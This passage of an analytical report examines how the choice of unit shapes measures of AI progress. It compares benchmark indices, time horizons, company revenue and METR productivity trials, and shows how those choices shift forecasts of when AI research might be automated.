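| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | | 167 |

If the two domain scales are comparable, GPT-6 Astra is 6 points stronger in mathematics than in software, which is about five months of progress at 14 points a year. This gap is modest compared with the 50-fold differences between time horizons, and some of it comes from what each company's models are best at, since the leader changes with the subject. These scores are from a single date, so testing whether the rates differ would require comparing how fast each index has risen since 2024. Developers target both domains, and computers can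 check the work in both. Testing whether this checking determines how fast AI improves would require an index of work graded by people, but each round of Epoch AI's work tasks has covered only six models.

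## Revenue, usage and productivity compared with benchmark rates

Customers judge AI's work when they decide whether to keep paying for it, so revenue is one measure that covers work a computer can't grade. Revenue is also on a ratio scale, so its doubling time is calculated the same way as the time horizon's. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) takes its figures from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, a factor of 12, or an average of one doubling every 3.3 months.

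The OpenAI revenue figures below come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI itself announced the user counts, and the later count may include products other than ChatGPT.

| Series | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue | Year to third quarter of 2026 | $1.4bn to $17bn | 3.3 months |
| | First to second quarter of 2026 | 144% | 2.3 months |
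| | Second to third quarter of 2026 | 47% | 5.4 months |
| OpenAI revenue | Year to third quarter of 2026 | almost 3× | about 8 months |
| | First to second quarter of 2026 | 18% | 13 months |
| | Second to third quarter of 2026 | almost 50% | about 5 months |
| OpenAI weekly users | October 2025 to September 2026 | 800 million to 1.2 billion | about 20 months |

Anthropic's yearly figure is close to the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found for time horizons, and OpenAI's is close to METR's original seven months. Both matches are probably coincidences. The two companies sell similar products, but in the second quarter one company's revenue grew 144% and the other's grew 18%, so a single company's revenue is a poor measure of how fast AI is improving overall.

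### Which series mislead on their own

User counts are the most misleading of these series. Like test scores, they have a ceiling, because a count of 1.2 billion can double fewer than three times before it exceeds the world's population. They also count someone who asks one question a week the same as someone who runs coding agents all day. OpenAI's revenue per weekly user roughly doubled over the year, though part of that revenue comes from businesses whose use the count may not capture.

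Anthropic's revenue overstates how fast AI revenue is growing because it started low and the company gained market share. If OpenAI's revenue a year earlier was about $3.4 billion, the two companies' combined revenue rose from about $4.8 billion to $27 billion, doubling every 4.8 months. Anthropic's share of that total rose from about 29% to 63%, which accounts for 1.1 of the 3.6 doublings in Anthropic's revenue.

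The combined figure adds up sales that the companies count differently. Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. If these methods stay constant, the difference doesn't affect each company's doubling time, but it can distort the market shares and the combined growth rate.

Annualised revenue, which scales a recent period's sales up to a full year, is even less reliable. OpenAI told investors that it ended September with about $50 billion in annualised revenue. That is about $12.5 billion a quarter, 25% more than it earned in the third quarter, because sales were growing during those months. A month earlier, it had given investors a figure of $70 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). The gap between the two figures is almost half a doubling, or about four months of growth at OpenAI's yearly pace.

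### The case for money

The case for using money anyway is that every other unit depends on somebody's choice of tasks. METR chose its software problems and Epoch AI chose its benchmarks, whereas buyers choose tasks they need done and pay more for those that matter more. Buyers also have a reason to notice bad work. Prices allow a bug fix to be compared with a translated contract without assuming how a model's ability relates to its test scores. A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark more easily than it can persuade companies to keep paying for a model that doesn't help them.

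These are good reasons to prefer money for judging AI's economic importance, but weaker reasons to use it for judging how fast models improve, because revenue also depends on prices, supply and customers' habits.

Revenue is price times quantity, and AI prices have been falling. If a company halves its price and its customers use three times as much, its revenue grows by only 50%. Anthropic said that price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. Adding that back raises its quarterly growth from 47% to 51%, but this doesn't show how fast revenue would have grown without the cuts, since lower prices also attract customers. OpenAI's growth picked up partly because of aggressive price cuts, which suggests that usage grew faster than revenue.

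If several companies sell equally good models, competition also lowers the price towards the cost of running them, however much the models help. A better model can then save its users more time while earning its developer less.

Revenue can also be limited by supply. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term commitments, which it said costs significantly more than computing power under its multi-year deals. A company that pays such prices is probably short of capacity, in which case its sales depend on how quickly it can get more chips as well as on how good its models are.

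Investors may be subsidizing part of the demand. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. That spending covers more than answering customers' requests, so OpenAI did not necessarily lose money on each sale. But if prices rose enough to cover all of its costs, some customers might buy less, in which case its current revenue would overstate the demand it could keep.

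Adoption also takes time, but this distorts the growth rate only while the delay is changing. If customers always start using a new ability a year after it appears, revenue follows the same curve a year late, with the same doubling time. But if the delay shrinks from 12 months to 9 over a year, customers take up 15 months of AI progress in those 12 months, and economic growth looks 25% faster than the progress behind it.

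### Trials of AI's effect on productivity

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems by measuring how AI affects its users. METR has run the best-known trials on software developers, who are among the heaviest users of AI. The table also includes a survey and a newer kind of experiment.

| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, February to June 2025 | Experienced open-source developers did their own tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection | 19% more time with AI (2% to 39% more) |
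| Second trial, from August 2025 | Same design, 10 returning developers | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| | Same design, 47 new developers | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| Survey, published May 2026 | 349 technical workers estimated the effect on themselves | Median 1.4–2× change in the value of their work |
| Pilot, published November 2026 | Participants did one fixed task with one of two models | 1.8× faster with the newer model |

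People often summarise the first two trials as a move from −20% to +20%. A doubling time can be calculated from working speed but not from these percentages, because they pass through zero. Taking 19% longer means working at 0.84 times the normal speed, and taking 18% less time means working at 1.22 times the normal speed. The second speed is 1.45 times the first, or about half a doubling.

Time horizons grew much more over roughly the same period. On METR's old suite, the horizon doubled 1.2 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and GPT-5, which was released as the second trial began, and 2.3 times by Claude Opus 4.5 that November. Either way, it doubled at least twice as often as the developers' speed. This comparison is rough because only some of the original developers returned and the two confidence intervals overlap slightly, so there may have been no change between the trials.

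*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains why METR no longer trusts this kind of trial. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

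Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take four hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 38, a saving of 32%. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task from a trial, the results will show no saving.

METR (2026) therefore treats its estimates as a probable lower bound, though it thinks a minority of the work was withheld. Other problems could push the result either way. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to record, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers, and estimates a speed-up of about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour high values.

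METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In the pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight.

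A 1.8× speed-up is 0.86 of a doubling. Fable 5 came out about four months after Opus 4.6 and scores 7 to 8 points higher on Epoch AI's index. At 4 to 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, that difference is equivalent to about one and a half to two doublings. People's speed again rose by fewer doublings than the time horizon, roughly half as many.

That ratio shouldn't be treated as a conversion rate. The pilot used a single task, which suits current models because a computer can easily measure how fast a script runs. The result also doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI, so it can't extend the series from the earlier trials.

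### Three meanings of uplift

Trials, surveys and company statistics can also disagree because AI changes which tasks people do. METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift, or productivity gain from AI. Uplift on old tasks is the time saved on the work people did before they had AI, and uplift on new tasks is the time saved on the work they choose once they have it. Uplift in value is the increase in what their work is worth.

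METR gives the example of an engineer who can write a document in one hour or a piece of code in five. With AI, each takes one hour. The value of the engineer's day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pieces of code, so it is always best to spend half the day on each.

1. Before AI, an eight-hour day produces 4 documents and 0.8 pieces of code. AI would cut that work to 4.8 hours, an uplift on old tasks of 67%.
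2. With AI, the day produces 4 documents and 4 pieces of code. Without AI, that work would take 24 hours, an uplift on new tasks of 200%.
3. The value of the day rises from 1.79 to 4, an uplift in value of 124%.

Uplift in value falls between the other two when people choose their tasks well. The same inequalities appear in price index theory, where the measured rise in the cost of living depends on whether economists use the shopping basket from before or after prices change.

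The gap between uplift and gain in value can become very large for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick. An agent might spend an hour building a dashboard that would have taken a programmer 80 hours but is worth only four hours of the programmer's time. The uplift is then 80-fold, but the gain in value is fourfold. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) works out the mathematics behind such cases.

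Time horizons are similarly weak as an economic unit, because they count the hours a person would need for a task even if nobody would pay for those hours. Money is a better unit, since nobody would pay for 80 hours of work to get a dashboard worth only four hours.

The distinction also matters for statistics from AI companies. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. If some of that code exists only because it became easy to write, the eightfold rise is weaker evidence of the work's value. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is based mainly on benchmark scores,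 so it doesn't depend on Kwa's assumption.

### Thresholds and sudden effects

Even a perfect measure of productivity need not rise at the same pace as a benchmark, because people have little use for a model until it is reliable enough. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. Giving it to an AI takes 10 minutes of instruction and 20 minutes of checking, and if the result is wrong the person has to do the whole task. The person can also skip the check, but then each mistake costs 600 minutes later. The model gains 2 logits a year:

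| Year | Chance of success | Minutes with checking | Minutes without checking | Speed-up from the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 83 | 538 | none (do it by hand) |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 310 | none |
| 2 | 88% | 37 | 82 | 1.6× |
| 3 | 98% | 31 | 21 | 2.9× |
| 4 | 99.8% | 30 | 11 | 5.2× |

The model improves on the benchmark at a constant rate throughout, but the economic effect is zero until the model passes 50%. The effect then grows quickly, with a further boost once the model is reliable enough for people to stop checking its work. Later it levels off, because the 10 minutes of instruction remain and limit the speed-up to 6×.

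Someone who overestimates the model in year 0 and uses it will take 83 minutes instead of 60. Such overestimation could explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, although the trial doesn't establish the cause.

Some measures of real work already resemble the early rows of this table. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a combined success rate of 3.3% on the Remote Labor Index for four earlier systems, including Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 41.3%. The two Claude models are 19 points apart on Epoch AI's index, which is little more than a year of progress at its usual pace. Yet Fable 5.2 missed Epoch AI's employee standard in Hong's tests, so a company that applied that standard would still not hand its work over to the model.

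The number of tasks past the threshold may matter more than how far past it they are. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%. The estimate is the share of work on which people regularly use Claude, 11%, multiplied by the logarithm of a fivefold speed-up. METR thinks this is probably too high, because people pick the tasks on which Claude helps most. By the same formula, doubling the speed-up on that 11% of work would add about 8%, while extending the fivefold speed-up to another 11% would add about 17%.

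Across the whole economy, the effect of AI progress depends on the thresholds of ability at which different tasks become worth handing over to AI. If those thresholds are evenly spaced, steady progress produces steady economic growth. If many valuable tasks have thresholds close together, the same progress produces a jump. Anthropic's 144% growth in a single quarter could be a jump of this kind, perhaps in coding, but its accounts would look the same if the growth came from new products, extra computing capacity or customers leaving a competitor.

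## How the unit changes the forecast date of automated AI research

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do AI research with little or no human help range from 2027 to the 2030s. Each of them combines four choices:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit of capability | METR's 50% time horizon |
| Growth curve | One doubling every 3.6 months |
| Threshold | A horizon of one working year |
| Link from the threshold to real research | An AI with that horizon can replace research staff |

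Benchmark data bear mainly on the unit and the curve. The threshold and the link rest far more on judgement.

### Dates from a horizon of one working week

In autumn 2026 the strongest models could do tasks that take a person about 40 hours, a working week. Reaching a longer threshold, in hours, takes log2(threshold / 40) doublings, and multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the wait. The table counts from November 2026 and uses two doubling times, 3.6 months from Kinniment and colleagues and METR's original seven months.

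| Threshold | Doublings away | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours), 50% success | 2.1 | 7 months (June 2027) | 14 months (January 2028) |
| Working year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 5.6 | 20 months (July 2028) | 40 months (March 2030) |
| Working year, 80% success | 8.1 | 29 months (April 2029) | 57 months (August 2031) |

The last row assumes that the 80% horizon stays 2.45 doublings behind the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5. This gap adds 9 months at the faster rate. Claude Opus 4.6's gap of 3.4 doublings would add 12 months. If the starting horizon is off by a factor of two, every date in a column moves by one doubling time.

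### Curves that bend

These dates assume that every doubling takes as long as the one before. Suppose instead that the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time, or 10% more:

| Threshold | Doublings get 10% shorter | Constant | Doublings get 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working year, 50% success | 16 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| Working year, 80% success | 21 months | 29 months | 42 months |
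| 100 working years, 50% success | 26 months | 44 months | 80 months |

The further away the threshold, the more the curve matters. If doublings keep getting 10% shorter, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months.

An infinite horizon may be possible because long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones. Cotra points out on Planned Obsolescence that several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but a month of programming divides fairly well and a project of several years nearly always does. An AI that reliably finished 80-hour tasks might then make progress on projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others doing the pieces. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague of Cotra's at METR has proposed measuring tasks instead by the calendar time a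 large team of people would need. If long tasks do split up this way, the horizon in solo working time could rise sharply while the horizon in team time rose steadily for the same models.

AI that speeds up its own development could also make growth faster than exponential. Ord shows that this feedback produces a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve becomes infinite, only if the time each cycle of improvement takes shrinks towards zero. In the example above, the 21st doubling would take 13 days. If developers still needed a month to train and test a successor, successive models could not improve that quickly, though growth could still be faster than exponential. Ord's condition doesn't apply to task splitting, which can make the horizon infinite while the AI's underlying ability improves at an ordinary pace.

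### Success rates on OpenAI's research tasks

Instead of horizons, forecasters can extrapolate the share of real research tasks that AI completes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises such figures, which OpenAI published in November 2026. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents succeeded without human intervention 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

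For the shorter tasks, that is a gain of 3.3 percentage points a month, or 0.15 logits a month. Extending each as a straight line from October gives very different dates for near-perfect success:

| Target | Straight line in percentages | Straight line in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of two-to-four-hour tasks | November 2027 | February 2028 |
| 99% of two-to-four-hour tasks | February 2028 | June 2029 |
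| 99.9% of two-to-four-hour tasks | February 2028 | September 2030 |
| 99% of four-to-eight-hour tasks | June 2028 | February 2029 |

The choice of unit barely changes the forecast date for a target of 90% but moves the date for 99% by 16 months. The line in percentages is less plausible near the top, since it continues past 100% and treats the last few failures as no harder to remove than the rest. But the lines in logits also have a flaw, because the one for longer tasks is steeper and overtakes the one for shorter tasks in December 2027, after which agents would do long tasks more reliably than short ones. Two measurements seven months apart can't support extrapolation over several years.

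OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better models may not explain all of the rise. The mix of tasks matters a great deal because success rates vary widely between them. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models. That gap is 2.4 logits, which would take about 16 months to close at the rate agents improved on the two-to-four-hour tasks.

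### Three horizons for three kinds of work

OpenAI's success rates also imply a time horizon, which shows how far its research tasks are from METR's. Taking the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours):

1. In October the success rates were −0.16 and −0.62 logits, a drop of 0.46 logits per doubling of task length.
2. The rate would therefore reach 50% about a third of a doubling below 2.8 hours, at roughly 2.2 hours.
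3. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes.
4. The horizon grew by 1.4 doublings in seven months, or one every five months.

This estimate is crude, and the March figure lies outside the bands that OpenAI measured. But 2.2 hours is more than four doublings short of 40 hours. If the horizon on OpenAI's tasks doubled every five months, it would reach a working month in May 2029 and a working year in November 2030, about two years later than on METR's suite at the faster rate.

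On software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the horizon may already be far longer than 40 hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts a 50% horizon of years to decades on such tasks by the end of 2026, but puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%. A forecaster who set the threshold at "one working year" without specifying the tasks could therefore conclude either that AI has nearly crossed it or that AI is four years away from it.

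Companies' own goals are similarly open to interpretation. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defined the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be consistent with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, because the 35% counts only unaided successes and the intern may have help. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents produced. The March 2028 goal is close to the date when the straight line in percentages reaches 99%, but this is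 a coincidence, since finishing nearly every half-day assignment is much easier than doing a researcher's job.

Anthropic's internal data lead to earlier dates. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

### What the timeline models assume

More elaborate forecasts simulate how AI progress feeds on itself. The three models below treat both bends in the curve differently:

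| Model | Main unit | Faster-than-exponential horizons | AI speeding its own development |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | Effective compute, with horizons for calibration | Allowed, and very influential | Yes, through coding and later through research judgement |
| METR's simplified model | Effective compute, without horizons | Excluded | Yes, through the share of tasks automated |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon as a function of compute | Excluded | Excluded |

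The original version of the AI Futures Model, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, estimates how much effective compute an "Automated Coder" would need. This is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The forecasters choose the time horizon such an AI would have, use the past relation between horizons and effective compute to estimate the compute required, and then simulate when a company will reach that amount. In the simulation, automated coding speeds up algorithmic progress.

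AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how much the inputs matter. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A plain exponential starting from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026 gives a rough idea of how much each change contributed:

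1. Three working years are 12.3 doublings away, which takes 68 months at 5.5 months per doubling.
2. At 4 months per doubling, the wait falls to 49 months.
3. Lowering the threshold to one year cuts it to 43 months, or September 2029.

The change of pace moves the date 19 months earlier, and the change of threshold moves it another 6 months. The mid-2028 forecast is more than a year earlier than September 2029, probably mainly because of the model's faster-than-exponential growth. Another forecaster, Eli Lifland, used the same model with different inputs and got mid-2030.

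METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), written by Kwa, criticises exactly this dependence. One of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, and changing it can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to determine this parameter. The simplified model has eight parameters and two equations:

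growth of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

Here S is algorithmic efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which f reaches 50%, and σ is the logistic curve. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, which in effect multiplies their labour by 2 when f is 50% and by 100 when f is 99%. The exponent α shrinks that benefit. At the middle of Kwa's ranges α is about 0.2, so 100 times the labour makes research only about 2.6 times as fast. The exponent β makes improvements harder to find as efficiency rises.

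A simplified calculation shows how the threshold and the link affect the forecast date in this model. In January 2026, Kwa's growth rates were 5× a year for efficiency and 2.6× for compute, or 13× combined. If that rate stays constant, 37.5% of tasks are automated at the start, and v is in the middle of Kwa's range, the automated share rises by 0.9 logits a year. It reaches 90% in January 2029, 99% in September 2031 and 99.9% in spring 2034. Across Kwa's range for v, the date for 99% runs from January 2029 to spring 2034. The full model, which also includes the feedback from automation and a slowdown in compute, has a median date of 2032 for 99%.

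Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments, not researchers' labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. Under this assumption, AI labour can't cause a runaway speed-up, and the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute growth halves, a 3.6-month doubling time becomes 7.2 months. With OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay grows to seven years because the extra doublings all come after the slowdown begins.

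Their starting trend has proved too slow. With a seven-month doubling time from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025, the horizon would reach one working month in early 2029, while the 40-hour horizon of autumn 2026 implies a date between June 2027 and January 2028. The slowdown they modelled lies mostly in the future, so this error is weak evidence of what would happen if compute growth fell.

### New anchors and the November revision

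By summer 2026 the AI Futures Project had added two alternatives to the time horizon for forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive. One is the revenue of the leading AI company. The other is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The forecasters came to prefer uplift because they disagree less about what level would count as full automation. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2×, an excess over 1× that doubles every five months, and a threshold of 20×. The excess has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. Kokotajlo found that all three measures gave nearly the same date. This is some evidence that the unit matters less than it seems to, though all three dates rest on one person's guesses.

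In November, the project moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to infer that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. All the forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

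The factor of 1.7 comes from crediting AI, as METR does, with about 80% of Anthropic's twofold speed-up (2^0.8 = 1.74). The same formula gives 1.3 with METR's lower speed-up estimate of 1.4, which covers models from all developers. The forecast now depends heavily on the slope of one company's benchmark index, rather than on the horizon's curve, as it did before.

The choice of measure also determines whether AI progress is ahead of or behind *AI 2027*, the project's detailed scenario for 2025 through 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. The November update, however, puts actual progress five months ahead of the scenario when measured by how much AI speeds up research.

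### The record of horizon forecasts

Forecasts made in horizon units have missed in both directions. The last column compares each with METR's results, using 40 hours for late 2026.

| Forecast of the 50% horizon | Forecast | Result | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility raised by ryan_greenblatt, for August 2025 | 8 hours | 2.3 hours | 1.8 too high |
| Cotra in January 2026, for the end of 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 hours | 0.7 too low |
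| Cotra in March 2026, for the end of 2026 | over 100 hours | about 40 hours | at least 1.3 too high |

In the first case, ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for such fast progress but did not present eight hours as a central forecast. Cotra's January forecast had an 80th percentile of 40 hours, so the result was at the edge of what she considered likely. An informal poll of METR staff in late 2025 was similarly low, with an average chance of 29% that the horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026.

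Cotra raised the forecast from 24 hours to over 100 in March, after the release of Opus 4.6, which succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. The increase seems to have been an overcorrection to one noisy result. This judgment is provisional because Cotra was forecasting for tasks like METR's earlier ones, not those in the November suite.

An error of one or two doublings is large when measured in hours, but it equals four to seven months of progress at the current pace. These forecasts were for dates less than a year ahead, though, and none required judging when AI could replace a researcher.

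### How much the unit moves the date

Converting a forecast to another unit does not change its date if the threshold is converted too. A working year is 5.6 doublings beyond 40 hours, or 23 to 28 points on Epoch AI's index at 4 to 5 points per doubling. At 14 points a year, that takes 19 to 24 months, compared with 20 months when the forecast is measured in time horizon. Some of this agreement results from the method, because the conversion rate comes from models measured in both units.

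The unit matters because forecasters extend a straight line in whichever unit they use. GPT-5 had a horizon of 3.6 hours on METR's January suite in August 2025, so the frontier has since gained about 2.4 hours a month. A straight line in hours would take 67 years to reach a horizon of one working year. Nobody makes that forecast, because past horizons fit an exponential far better. For OpenAI's success rates, the data have not yet similarly ruled out the alternative straight lines.

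The table shows how far each choice moves the forecast date when the others stay the same. Unless a row specifies otherwise, the starting point is a working year at 50% success on METR's tasks, which is forecast for July 2028.

| Choice changed | Shift in the date |
|---|---|
| Unit: index points instead of time horizon | 1 month earlier to 4 months later |
| Unit: logits instead of percentages, for 99% success on OpenAI's shorter tasks | 16 months later |
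| Curve: a 7-month doubling time instead of 3.6 | 19 months later |
| Curve: each doubling 10% shorter or longer than the last | 4 months earlier or 5 months later |
| Threshold: a working month instead of a year | 13 months earlier |
| Threshold: 80% success instead of 50% | 9 months later |
| Threshold: 99% of research automated instead of 90%, in the shortcut for METR's model | 32 months later |
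| Link: OpenAI's research tasks instead of METR's suite | 15 to 28 months later |

The unit accounts for a few months of the spread in forecast dates when the threshold is modest, and for more than a year only when the threshold is near-perfect performance, where percentages and logits diverge. The definition of the threshold and the choice of tasks each move the date by one to three years, and these effects add up. Someone who requires 99% of research to be automated, judged on a company's own tasks, will expect a much later date than someone who requires a time horizon of one working month on METR's suite, even if they agree about every measurement so far.

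The effect is even larger among forecasters who use no benchmark. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.
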